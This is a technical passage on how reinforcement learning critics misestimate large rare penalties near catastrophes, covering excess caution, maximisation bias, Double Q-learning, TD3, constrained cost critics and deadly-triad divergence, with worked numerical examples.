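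Early caution sometimes fades. *BXRL* (2026) follows one training run of a simulated driver that learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method. In the first million steps, the driver learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane. Its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37, and then to 0.85 by 4 million steps. After that it learned to drive faster and collided more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the collision penalties. Its caution probably faded because it was still on the road and could try small increases in speed. An agent that refuses to enter an area cannot lose its caution gradually in this way.

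### Experiments that change only the penalty

The most direct way to study a penalty's effect on behaviour is to change only its size, as Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) did for some of the baselines in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained soft actor-critic agents with a penalty of either 1 or 1000 for every step outside a safe region.

In one task, a simulated vehicle had to follow a path that weaved 2.5 metres to either side, but the lane extended only 1.8 metres from the centre, so good tracking conflicted with safety. In the other, a quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top was above a ceiling. Yun and colleagues trained ten agents per setting and tested each in 1,000 episodes. The table also includes their method, which corrects every action so that a safe recovery remains possible. Tracking error is the root mean squared distance from the path, measured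 only sideways for the vehicle. It is averaged over the middle half of the training runs.

| Task | Agent | Safe episodes | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Penalty 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle | Penalty 1000 | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Vehicle | Provably safe method | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor | Penalty 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Quadrotor | Penalty 1000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Quadrotor | Provably safe method | 100% | 0.59 m |

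The vehicle's reward function explains why a penalty of 1 failed. When the path is at its widest, a vehicle at the edge of the lane is 0.7 metres from the path. The reward function subtracts 50 × (0.7/1.8)², or about 7.6 points, per step at that distance, so the agent does better by leaving the lane and losing 1 point. The penalty gave the agent too little reason to stay in the lane, so its violations don't show whether its critic had errors.

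A penalty of 1000 is about 130 times the reward lost by staying at the edge. The agent stayed safe but kept further from the path than safety required. If we ignore the limits on the vehicle's motion, following the path perfectly up to the edge would give an error of about 0.35 metres, and driving straight down the middle would give 1.77. The heavily penalised agent's error was roughly midway between the two. The provably safe method had half that error and no violations, so much of the caution was unnecessary for an agent that could control the vehicle that well.

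This still does not isolate spillover, because Yun and colleagues do not report the critics' values. Soft actor-critic learns the value of a policy that includes random moves, and keeping away from the edge may be correct for such a policy. Very large targets may also have disturbed training in other ways. The provably safe method also uses a model of the vehicle's motion, which the penalised agents did not have.

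Their set-up would suit the test because it includes a policy known to be safe. One could start that policy 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane, measure its return, and compare it with the estimate for the same position from the critic trained with the heavy penalty. Training with penalties of 10 and 100 would also show whether tracking keeps getting worse after the violations stop.

The quadrotor results are weaker evidence of excess caution. The 95% confidence intervals for the two penalties, 0.72 to 1.36 metres and 1.02 to 1.48 metres, overlap widely. Both agents started from a policy already trained to fly the loop, which may have limited the effect of early penalties.

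*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) also varied only the penalty, using a PPO agent that had to avoid pillars under limited observation. It raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and 10, with ten training runs at each higher value, and measured how close the agent came to a pillar. The higher penalties changed the safety margin only partially and unreliably, whereas adding a reward term based on distance to the pillars produced a margin in every run.

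That result is consistent with a max backup, in which a larger collision penalty gives the agent no reason to keep its distance if it can still turn away. But PPO does not use a max backup, and the study compares behaviour rather than critic values, so it does not isolate spillover either. The penalties were also far smaller in magnitude than −1000. According to the paper, a very large penalty might outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

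Practitioners report excess caution. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes tuning the robot's reward, which includes collision penalties, by trial. Smaller values made the policies more aggressive and dangerous, and larger ones made them more "skittish". Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, similarly say that badly tuned penalties lead either to overly conservative policies or to persistent violations. Neither statement comes with a measurement that would show whether the caution came from an inaccurate critic or from an accurate one trained with too large a penalty.

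### Bombs that the agent should have placed

Agents that play Pommerman, a game based on Bomberman, are a well-known example of apparent excess caution. They can place bombs to destroy wooden walls and opponents. A bomb explodes ten steps later and kills anyone within reach of its flames, including the agent that placed it. *Pommerman* (2018), which introduced the game as a benchmark, notes that placing bombs correlates strongly with losing but is necessary for winning. According to *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents commonly learn not to place any.

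Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the chance that an agent kills itself if it places a bomb and then moves at random. On a typical starting board, the chance was between 38% and 46%, depending on the agent's corner. On an empty board, the best case, it was 16%. In a narrow corridor, only one of the 5⁹ possible action sequences, or about one in 2 million, was safe. If an agent needs eight bombs to reach its opponents and each has a 40% chance of killing it, it dies on the way 98% of the time.

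The rewards were −1 for losing, 0 for a draw and 1 for winning, plus small bonuses such as 0.01 for destroying a piece of wood. A bomb that destroys one piece therefore has a positive expected short-term reward only if the risk of death is below about 1%. For a beginner that moves at random, a correct critic would assign a lower value to placing a bomb than to not placing one.

Gao and colleagues trained agents with PPO against opponents that never moved. After 5,000 iterations of 80 games each, the success rate was still zero. They then added a module that looked ahead and removed actions certain to lead to death, and the agents learned the task. So the agents could learn to use bombs instead of giving them up, if they survived the explosions long enough.

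The experiment points to true risk from exploration as a sufficient cause, but it cannot rule out spillover. Removing the deadly actions also removes the deaths from the training data, and any spillover from them. Gao and colleagues report success rates but not the number of bombs, so the failed agents may have avoided bombs or kept dying from them. The penalty was also only −1, which is no larger in magnitude than the reward for winning.

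An agent that never places a bomb may not be too cautious. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) describes a weakness in the game's standard scripted opponent, which a player can block diagonally so that it gets stuck on its own bomb. Training an agent to win this way without placing bombs is not difficult, and avoiding bombs is a sound strategy against that opponent.

### Why a designer might spread the penalty anyway

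A penalty can also have too little effect. Lipton and colleagues warn that a network may forget it once the old falls have dropped out of the replay buffer. While those falls remain, avoidance preserves excess caution because the agent lacks safe data to raise its estimate. But avoidance can later end that caution, since the agent has no new falls to keep the estimate low after the old ones are gone.

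Lipton and colleagues built a small test problem called Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hill moves left or right by 0.01 per step, with random noise of about the same size. The reward grows with height, but if the player passes the right-hand edge at 1.0, it falls and the episode ends. To do well, the player only needs to turn back at some threshold before the edge. DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it collapsed to always moving right, and the player kept falling off the edge periodically.

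Lipton and colleagues found that replaying catastrophes more often did not improve on DQN in their tests. This is surprising, because it would have worked in the linear example. They suggest that the agent needs to learn about a wider danger zone.

Their method, intrinsic fear, uses the catastrophe-predicting network from the previous section, here called F, to lower the critic's targets. F predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The states within that radius before a catastrophe go into the danger buffer, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe one. The Q-learning target, with discounting left out, becomes

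y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where the fear factor λ sets how strongly the predicted danger counts. At a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

In the corridor, this causes a max backup to spread caution. Suppose the fear network outputs 1 in the five states nearest the edge and 0 elsewhere. With λ = 40 and no discounting, walking out from state 1 passes through four more danger states and incurs a total penalty of 160. Stepping from state 2 to state 1 for the reward of 10 therefore returns 10 − 40 − 160 = −190, while leaving at once returns −120, so the agent gives up a reward it could have collected safely. By the test above, this caution is unwarranted, but the designer accepts it as a margin against forgetting and other mistakes. With λ = 0.5, stepping in returns 7.5 and the agent takes the reward.

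Lipton and colleagues used these settings:

| Task | Fear radius | Fear factor |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 steps | 40 |
| Cart-Pole | 20 steps | not stated |
| Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway | 5 steps | 0.5 |

Lipton and colleagues chose the longer radius for Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, after a first attempt with a short radius failed. In some runs the agent survived for millions of steps, while in others it had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear network gave a non-zero score only for the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to recover. In the more successful runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspect that grading danger from mild to certain gives the agent a more useful signal. They found the pattern by inspecting runs by hand rather than through a controlled experiment, so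 this explanation is tentative.

The fear network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, so its scores are not true probabilities. Suppose the danger buffer holds 100 states and the safe buffer 10,000. A state that appears once in the danger buffer and 100 times in the safe buffer gets a score of 0.5, although a catastrophe followed only about 1% of the visits. The exaggerated scores give early warning, but λ times the score can greatly overstate the expected penalty.

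The method's main theorem limits what the extra caution can cost. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear network is accurate and an optimal policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, then

loss in average reward per step ≤ λε

For λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. For λ = 40 with the same ε, it could be as much as 0.4, and once ε reaches 2.5%, the bound equals the whole range of possible rewards and so guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the best behaviour is close to the danger, as in Adventure Seeker, where the reward is highest just below the edge. A second theorem shows that the loss from the fear network's errors shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

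Lipton and colleagues also found that training with a large fear factor λ was more stable when they raised λ gradually from 0. In Adventure Seeker, λ reached its full value after 1,000 steps. One likely reason the gradual increase helped is that an untrained fear network may give every state a score near 0.5. With λ = 40, the fear penalty would then subtract about 20 from every target before the agent had learned where the danger was.

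In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Results varied more in the Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agents earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes than DQN. In Seaquest, they earned more reward but lost lives about as often, so greater safety does not explain their higher scores. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, DQN earned nothing in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly, probably because the danger signal gave it something to learn from before its first successful crossing.

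## Overestimation and underestimation of the penalty

Spillover requires shared parameters, but a critic's estimate of a penalty can be wrong even when every state has its own table entry. If a catastrophe occurs randomly, the learner must estimate its probability from limited samples. The resulting errors in value are proportional to the penalty, and a backup that takes a maximum or a minimum turns them into a systematic bias.

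### Two actions with a small risk

Suppose an agent at a junction can choose between two actions. Each ends the episode and gives a reward of −1000 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise, so each has an expected value of −10. The agent has tried each action 100 times and estimates its value as the average reward.

| Falls in 100 tries | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | −10 |
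| 2 | 18% | −20 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −30 or lower |

The estimate for a single action is correct on average. Its standard deviation is 1000 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 100), or about 10, and is proportional to the penalty.

The higher of the two estimates averages −4.8, which is above the true value of −10. In 60% of cases, at least one action has no recorded fall, so the higher estimate is 0. If two learners instead estimate the same action from separate sets of 100 tries, the lower of their estimates averages −15.2, which is below the true value. With a penalty of −10,000, the true value is −100 and the two averages are −48 and −152, so both biases are ten times as large.

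More data reduces the bias slowly. With 10,000 tries per action, the maximum is still about 0.56 too high. With a constant step size, the bias stops shrinking. At a step size of 0.1, the estimate fluctuates as much as an average over 19 tries, no matter how long training lasts.

### How the maximum hides a penalty

Q-learning bootstraps from the higher estimate, so it makes the junction look safer than it is. This upward error is called maximisation bias. Thrun and Schwartz investigated it in 1993, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, recount. If m actions have the same true value and their estimates have random errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by up to

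γε (m − 1)/(m + 1)

Ignoring the discount factor, this is a third of ε with two actions and 82% of ε with ten. In the junction example, the maximum averages −1.7 with four risky actions and −0.1 with ten. With ten actions, the penalty has almost disappeared, although every action still has a 1% chance of catastrophe.

Van Hasselt and colleagues prove a lower bound that does not require random errors. Suppose all m actions have the true value V, the errors add up to zero, and their mean squared size is D. Then

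max Q ≥ V + √(D/(m − 1))

If the learner has recorded no falls for one action and two for the other, its estimates are 0 and −20. D is then 100, and the maximum estimate is 10 too high, which is the smallest error the bound allows.

Such errors can change the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent can avoid the junction by taking a detour with a reward of −7. The detour is the better choice, but in 60% of cases the agent estimates the junction's value as 0 and goes there. With only one risky action at the junction, it would make this mistake in 37% of cases.

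Bootstrapping adds up the errors. Suppose the agent must survive ten junctions in a row. Without discounting, the first junction's true value is −96, but Q-learning's estimate averages −47.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that raising every value equally would leave the agent's choices unchanged. Overestimation does harm because it differs between states and actions. They also distinguish it from deliberate optimism about untried actions, which encourages useful exploration. Here the learner has tried the action 100 times and appears to have good evidence that it is safe. The overestimate is corrected when a catastrophe occurs, which takes 100 more tries on average if the risk is 1%.

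In six Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted returns that its best learned policy achieved. The estimates were consistently too high, in some games vastly so. In two games with extreme overestimates, the scores dropped when the overestimation began. The games were deterministic, so chance in the environment cannot explain the errors. In a smaller test, they fitted polynomials to exact, noise-free values at a few sampled states, and the maximum over ten actions was still too high almost everywhere.

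### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two tables, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one of them. To update A, the learner picks the next action with A and looks up its value in B:

y = r + γ Q_B(s′, argmax Q_A(s′, a′))

Here argmax means the action with the highest value. If table A happens to have no recorded falls for an action, this does not affect B's record. When each table has its own 100 tries of each action, the value from B averages −10, the correct value.

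Double Q-learning is unbiased here only because both actions are equally good. Suppose instead that one is a safe exit worth 0 and the other is the risky action from earlier sections, which gives +1 in 99% of cases and −1000 in 1%. The state's true value is 0. Q-learning's estimate is +1 if it has recorded no falls and 0 otherwise, so it averages +0.37. Double Q-learning picks the risky action with A in the same 37% of cases, and B's estimate for that action averages −9.01, so the resulting estimate of the state's value averages −3.3.

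Making the penalty ten times larger leaves Q-learning's error at +0.37, because the maximum can never exceed the ordinary reward, while Double Q-learning's error grows to −36. When a safe exit is available, Q-learning is therefore the more accurate of the two, the reverse of their usual ranking. With enough data and suitable step sizes, both methods converge to the correct value when values are stored in a table.

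Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses the target network as the second estimator:

y = r + γ Q_target(s′, argmax Q_critic(s′, a′))

Its estimates on Atari were much closer to the true returns, and it scored much higher on several games. But the target network learned from nearly the same data as the critic. If both learned from the same 100 tries at the junction, they have the same lucky records, and the average is again −4.8.

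*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) confirms that overestimation persists in Double DQN. The paper's method trains two Q-functions as separate outputs of one network. Each learns from its own batches and uses the other's target copy to evaluate actions. Across 57 Atari games, the method outperformed Double DQN on 47 and reduced overestimation further.

The batches still come from one replay buffer, so neither output can learn about a catastrophe that the buffer does not contain. Splitting the buffer would make the estimates more independent, but each would be based on less data. If each output were trained on only 50 of the 100 tries, the chance that its data contained no fall for a given action would rise from 37% to 61%.

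### The lower of two critics

In continuous control, an actor-critic method trains a separate policy network, the actor, to choose actions that the critic values highly. This training has an effect similar to taking an explicit maximum in the backup, which these methods don't do. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove under some basic assumptions that it also leads to overestimation.

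"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" measured overestimation on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes. DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, clearly overestimated. An actor-critic version of Double DQN overestimated about as much, because the policy changed so slowly that the current and target networks stayed very similar. Double Q-learning with two actors and two critics reduced the bias but did not remove it.

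Their algorithm, TD3, uses the lower of two critics' estimates for the actor's next action a′:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Both estimates come from target networks. In the measurements, this rule greatly reduced the overestimation.

The table shows several rules applied to the junction, assuming each critic has its own 100 tries of each action. One rule, Maxmin Q-learning, takes the lowest estimate of each action across several Q-tables and then the highest of these values across actions.

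| Rule | Average estimate (true value −10) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning: maximum in one table | −4.8 |
| Average of two tables, then maximum | −6.2 |
| Maxmin with two tables | −9.8 |
| Double Q-learning | −10.0 |
| TD3: first critic's best action, lower estimate | −12.0 |
| Lower of two estimates, only one action available | −15.2 |
| Maxmin with four tables | −15.5 |

TD3's error is smaller when the actor has a choice of actions, because the actor tends to select overestimated ones, which partly offsets the underestimation from taking the minimum of the two critics. This offset disappears when only one action is available. For example, if the agent has to take ten risky steps in a row, with one action at each, the first step is worth −96, but TD3's minimum rule gives about −142.

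Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation because a policy avoids undervalued actions, so its updates do not spread their errors. This reasoning holds if the agent has an alternative action. On a forced path it has none, so each TD target passes the inflated penalty back to the previous state.

The figures overstate the effect for critics that share a replay buffer, as TD3's do. If the critics' errors are roughly normal and have a correlation of ρ, the bias from taking the minimum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the inflation of 5.2 falls to about 1.7. If both critics fit the same 100 tries perfectly, their estimates are equal and the minimum has no effect. The inflation therefore depends on how much the estimates differ, and a rare target of −1000 can make them differ more than ordinary rewards can.

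Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates also favours actions with more certain estimates, which Fujimoto and colleagues consider a benefit because it makes policy updates safer. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure loss of 12 and a risky action worth −10. With independent critics, the risky action appears to be worth −15.2 on average, so the agent tends to choose the sure loss. When it does, this unwarranted caution lowers its expected return by 2. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats underestimation in TD3-type critics as an error in its own right.

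### Bias that varies from state to state

A catastrophe makes some estimates much noisier than others, so a single correction for the whole task cannot suit every state. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, derive a lower bound on Q-learning's overestimate in a simple case. The agent moves to a state with k equally good actions, whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and has tried each one N times. The bias is at least

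γ/√(π log 2) × σ√(log k)/√N

For two actions, the bound simplifies to γσ/√(πN). At the risky junction, σ ≈ 99.5, so the bound is 5.6 before discounting. The exact overestimate is 5.2, which is lower because the rewards there are not normally distributed. At an ordinary junction, where rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the bound is 0.056. Q-learning therefore overestimates the value of the risky junction by about a hundred times as much as that of the ordinary one, which draws the agent toward the risky junction.

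Their method mixes the two earlier targets. If a* is the best next action according to table A, the target in terms of expected values is

y = r + γ [β Q_A(s′, a*) + (1 − β) Q_B(s′, a*)]

With β = 1 this is Q-learning, and with β = 0 it is double Q-learning. The learner keeps a distribution of returns for each action and compares its variance with the average variance over all actions in that state. It sets β to 0.25 if the action's variance is more than 1.25 times the average, to 0.75 if it is less than 0.75 times the average, and to 0.5 in between.

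Döring and colleagues tested this on a grid world with a region of low, very noisy rewards. Q-learning strongly overestimated the value of entering the region, double Q-learning underestimated values, and the mixture had much smaller errors than either. On ten Atari games, the mixture scored higher overall than the plain and double versions and never failed completely. On simulated robots, it improved on single and double critics but performed far worse than the lower-of-two rule.

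Variance can reflect a danger only after the learner has recorded it. At the risky junction, there is a 13% chance that neither table has recorded a fall for a given action. That action then appears to have no variance, so the method relies more on Q-learning if the other action has recorded falls. The weights make no difference here, because both tables give a value of 0.

### Escapes that the critic cannot represent

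Taking a maximum can also hide a penalty even without noise. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) describes a "delusional bias", which arises when a backup combines action choices that no single policy the critic can represent would make together. Each maximum is computed as if the agent were free to choose the best action in that state. But a critic with limited parameters may be unable to give the right action the highest value in one state without giving the wrong action the highest value in another.

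Suppose an agent crosses a ledge with two positions, X and then Y. It has to step left at X and right at Y. At each position, the other action takes it over the edge and gives a reward of −1000. The critic has identical features for X and Y, so it always gives the same action the higher value at both.

Suppose the learner trains on Y first and learns a value of 0 for stepping right. It copies the critic to the target network and trains on X, where stepping left now gets a target of 0.99 × 0 = 0. This overwrites what it learned at Y, because the features are the same. After another copy, it trains on the step that leads onto the ledge, which has its own features, and gives it a value of 0.

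The learned policy steps left twice and falls at Y, so the true value of stepping onto the ledge is −980. If the policy stepped right twice, it would fall at X and the value would be −990. The value of 0 is correct for a policy that steps left and then right, but this critic cannot represent that policy. Training on equal numbers of transitions from X and Y only partly corrects the estimate, which settles at −495, about half the true size.

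Lu and colleagues' own example has no catastrophe. Continuing in all four states would earn 2, but the critic cannot represent a policy that continues in both the second and the third. The best policy it can represent earns 0.5. Q-learning with an exploration rate of 0.5 settles on a policy that earns only 0.3, but it finds the better one if it leaves out the inconsistent backups.

Lu and colleagues stress that this bias has a different source from the noise that double Q-learning addresses. More data does not remove it. A larger network may resolve a particular conflict, such as the one on the ledge, but no network of fixed size can represent every combination of choices. Their demonstrations use small linear critics and do not establish how often such conflicts arise in large networks near a catastrophe.

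Their remedy stores several candidate values for each action, along with the choices each value depends on. The learner discards a value as soon as no setting of the critic's parameters can produce all those choices. On the ledge, this would remove the 0 and leave −980 and −990. When the values are stored in a table and the policy is constrained, the method provably finds the best policy the critic can represent. For larger problems, they suggest only heuristics.

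### Cost critics that underestimate danger

Constrained reinforcement learning gives a fall a positive cost instead of a negative reward and sets a limit d on the expected total cost. A common method trains one critic for reward, Q_r, and another for cost, Q_c. The policy then maximises

Q_r − λ(Q_c − d)

where the learner raises the weight λ if the estimated cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

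Whenever λ is positive, the policy favors actions with a low estimated cost, which tend to be those with too few recorded falls. If a fall at the junction costs 1000, each action has an expected cost of 10, but the lower of the two estimates averages 4.8. The critic underestimates cost, whereas Q-learning overestimates value, but both make the danger look too small. If the cost limit is 7, both actions exceed it, but in 60% of cases at least one has an estimated cost of zero.

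Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such errors matter more for costs than for rewards. A reward critic can be far off and still rank actions correctly, but a cost estimate must also be on the same side of the limit as the true cost, or the learner moves λ in the wrong direction.

In tests on two tasks, the critic in SAC-Lag, a version of soft actor-critic with a cost limit, severely underestimated costs, and the policy often exceeded the limit. The critic's estimates were checked at intervals during training against the actual discounted costs from 100 episodes of the current policy.

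Their remedy trains several cost critics that start from different weights, and uses an upper confidence bound:

Q_UCB = mean of the critics + k × their standard deviation

With two critics and k = 1, this equals the higher of the two estimates, whereas TD3 takes the lower. For one action with independent critics, the higher estimate averages 15.2 instead of 10. Applying TD3's minimum to a cost critic would give an average of 4.8 and make the underestimation worse.

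When Wu and colleagues set k to 0 in their full algorithm, violations rose significantly, and on two tasks the final policy still exceeded the limit. Setting k too high reduced the reward. On PointButton2, a navigation task with rare costs, even the upper bound did not overestimate the cost early in training. All the critics learn from the same data, so their disagreement may not reveal a danger missing from that data.

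Underestimation also occurs outside off-policy methods. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found it in constrained policy optimization and the PID Lagrangian method, using 1,000 episodes to estimate each true cost. The paper's remedy keeps a memory of recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to the target in states that resemble them. The learner reduces this extra cost when its estimates exceed the costs it observes. The remedy significantly reduced violations while earning about as much reward as the comparison methods.

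For fixed data sets, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the cost critic to give high values to unsafe actions and to actions missing from the data.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, correct the bias using the distribution of costs. Each critic predicts M evenly spaced quantiles of this distribution, where a quantile is the cost that a given share of outcomes does not exceed. The learner pools the quantiles from all critics and can drop the lowest ones to raise the average.

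A critic with too few quantiles can miss a rare catastrophe. With M = 25, the highest quantile is at 98%, so even a perfectly trained critic would miss a 1% chance of catastrophe and estimate the expected penalty as 0. With M = 100, the highest quantile is at 99.5%, and the critic correctly estimates 10. Dropping the lowest ten quantiles raises that estimate to 11.1.

In navigation tasks with rare costs, Li and colleagues pooled the quantiles without dropping any, because dropping too many can slow learning. Their critic's bias shrank toward zero during training, while the other methods were either too conservative or unstable. But early in training the critic underestimated costs, and the agent exceeded the cost limit. They conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is the main problem, more than how the agent explores.

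### Which error to expect near a cliff

Whether temporal-difference learning overestimates or underestimates the penalty depends on the backup rule, whether the agent has a safe exit, and whether the data contain any falls.

| Method | Likely error in the size of the danger |
|---|---|
| Any of these methods, before the data contain a fall | Too small |
| Q-learning and DQN, several risky actions | Too small |
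| Double DQN | Too small, but usually less so |
| Double Q-learning with separate data, equally risky actions | Little or none |
| Double Q-learning with separate data, one safe exit | Too large |
| TD3, and soft actor-critic with two critics | Too large if the critics disagree |
| A single cost critic under a cost limit | Too small |
| Cost critics with an upper confidence bound | Too large once they have seen falls |

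On the dry floor of the corridor, tabular Q-learning has none of these errors once it has converged, because every outcome is certain. A network can still have them, because its approximation errors have the same effect as random outcomes. Spillover can also outweigh these errors. For example, if one fall lowers the estimated value of every action at a state by 20, a maximisation bias of 5 still leaves the state looking too dangerous.

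The measurements support these signs unevenly. The Atari and robot experiments average over all the states an agent visits, and none isolates states near a large, rare penalty. The measurements of cost critics come closer, because those critics estimate only the danger. For reward critics near a cliff, the signs follow mainly from the arithmetic.

The error can also change sign during a single training run. Neither of TD3's two critics reflects the penalty for a catastrophe until the replay buffer contains one. After that, their estimates of the action's value may differ, and taking the minimum then exaggerates the penalty.

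## Divergence, the deadly triad and target networks

The biases in the previous section have a limit, because an average of recorded outcomes can never be worse than the penalty itself. But when bootstrapping is combined with function approximation and off-policy data (the deadly triad), an error in the critic can feed into the critic's own targets and grow without limit. *Reinforcement Learning* traces this loop to the lack of a fixed objective.

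A penalty of −1000 can give such a loop a large initial error. It may also make learning diverge where a penalty of −1 would not, depending on the type of critic and the backup.

### Two states and one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains divergence using the smallest well-known example, which comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The critic has a single weight, w, and gives one state the value w and the next state the value 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0.

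Suppose the learner updates only the first state. The TD error is γ × 2w − w, so each update changes the weight to

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by a factor of 1.098 per update. The estimate never reaches its target because changing the estimate by 1 changes the target by 1.98.

Now suppose both states are safe, but learning about a fall elsewhere has shifted w to −100. The first state's value passes −1000 after 25 updates, although none of them involves a fall. After another 25, it is below −10,000, which is worse than any return in the task. If w had shifted only to −1, the value would still have reached −1000, but after 74 updates instead of 25.

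This divergence requires off-policy data. Suppose the second state leads back to itself 99% of the time and otherwise ends the episode. An agent that follows this route visits the second state an average of 100 times for each visit to the first. The update at the first state adds 0.98αw to w. Each of the 99 steps from the second state back to itself subtracts 0.04αw, and the step that ends the episode subtracts 4αw, so w shrinks toward 0. If the learner instead updates the two states equally often, an update at the second state subtracts only 0.08αw on average, and w grows. It takes more than 12 updates at the second state to offset one at the first.

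A replay buffer can contain this kind of imbalance near a cliff. Old transitions may lead into states that the agent has since learned to avoid, so the buffer holds few transitions that start in those states.

A small change can also stop the example from diverging. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable number, u, so that the values became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values seemed to diverge at first, but then recovered and converged to 0. They can recover because u grows along with w, which brings the ratio of the two values closer to 1. Once the first value reaches 99% of the second, the first state's TD error is zero and the growth stops. Updates at the second state can then bring both values down.

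### What the size of the penalty changes

The same reasoning applies to any linear critic that evaluates a fixed policy. Let x be the features of a state-action pair and x′ the average features of the next pair under that policy. The expected update is

w ← w + α(b − Aw), with A = E[x(x − γx′)ᵀ] and b = E[r x]

where the averages run over the training data. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, give the same two quantities in matrix form. The reward r appears only in b. If w* is the solution of Aw* = b, the error e = w − w* changes according to

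e ← (I − αA)e

where I is the identity matrix. The rewards have dropped out. Whether the error shrinks or grows depends on the features, the discount factor, the step size, the policy and the data, but not on the penalty.

In the two-state example, A is −0.98. If the step from the first state to the second now gives a reward of −1000, the equation Aw* = b has the solution w* = +1020, a positive value that makes no sense for a step with a large negative reward. The updates move the weight away from this solution anyway. Starting from 0, the weight is about −9,500 after 25 updates. With a reward of −1, it would be exactly a thousandth as large after every update, so about −9.5 after 25.

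So the size of the penalty does not determine whether a linear learner diverges. In this example, with a penalty ten times larger, the error reaches any given size about 25 updates sooner.

Fellows and colleagues give a sufficient condition for stability with a linear critic: for every setting of the weights, γ times the typical size of the values at the next states is smaller than the typical size of the values at the states in the data. On-policy data meet this condition because, over the long run, the next states have the same distribution as the states in the data. The condition fails in the two-state example with updates only at the first state, where the next-state value has size 1.98|w| after multiplying by γ and the first state's value has size |w|.

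### When the size can matter

The linear result assumes a fixed policy. In Q-learning, the greedy action depends on w, so A can change during training. If the weights start at zero and the data stay the same, multiplying every reward by ten still multiplies every weight by ten, because the maximum scales with the values. But increasing only the penalty can change which action is greedy, and therefore change A.

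Suppose the second state also has an exit with a value of 0 that does not depend on w. If w is −100, the maximum is 0, so the first state's target is 0 and w moves 10% closer to 0 with each update. If w is +100, the maximum is 200 and w still grows by 9.8% per update. A max backup therefore stops a downward loop as long as one good action is unaffected, but it does not stop an upward one. This fits how Achiam and colleagues describe divergence in deep Q-learning, as a drift to unrealistically high values.

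A fall can still start an upward loop. If the gradients of a fatal pair and a safe pair have an inner product of −0.2 instead of 0.2, the first fall raises the safe pair's value by 20.

Large penalties can also affect stability through prioritised replay, which selects training data by TD error and so changes A, an average over that data. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested priorities proportional to the TD error raised to powers of up to 2. Suppose one fall has an error of 1000 and a million other transitions have errors of about 0.1. With a power of 2, the fall would account for about 99% of all draws until its error shrank. Until then, the learner would rarely update the safe states, including those whose updates keep the shared weights from growing too large.

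With a neural network, the TD error itself enters the stability condition. Fellows and colleagues derive a bound that contains the TD error multiplied by the curvature of the network's output. For a network with one weight and a transition that ends the episode, the relevant quantity is

δQ″ − (Q′)²

where Q′ and Q″ are the first and second derivatives of the estimate with respect to the weight. A negative value favours stability. If Q′ = 1 and Q″ = −0.01, an error of −1 gives −0.99, while an error of −1000 gives +9.

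A positive value means the proof of stability fails, but learning doesn't necessarily diverge. The target for a fall is fixed, so a small enough gradient step still reduces the fall's error. But the step also changes shared weights, which changes the targets of other states. Achiam and colleagues list a related failure, in which the step is so large that the linear approximation becomes inaccurate. Making the error a thousand times larger multiplies the approximated change by a thousand, but the leading neglected terms by a million.

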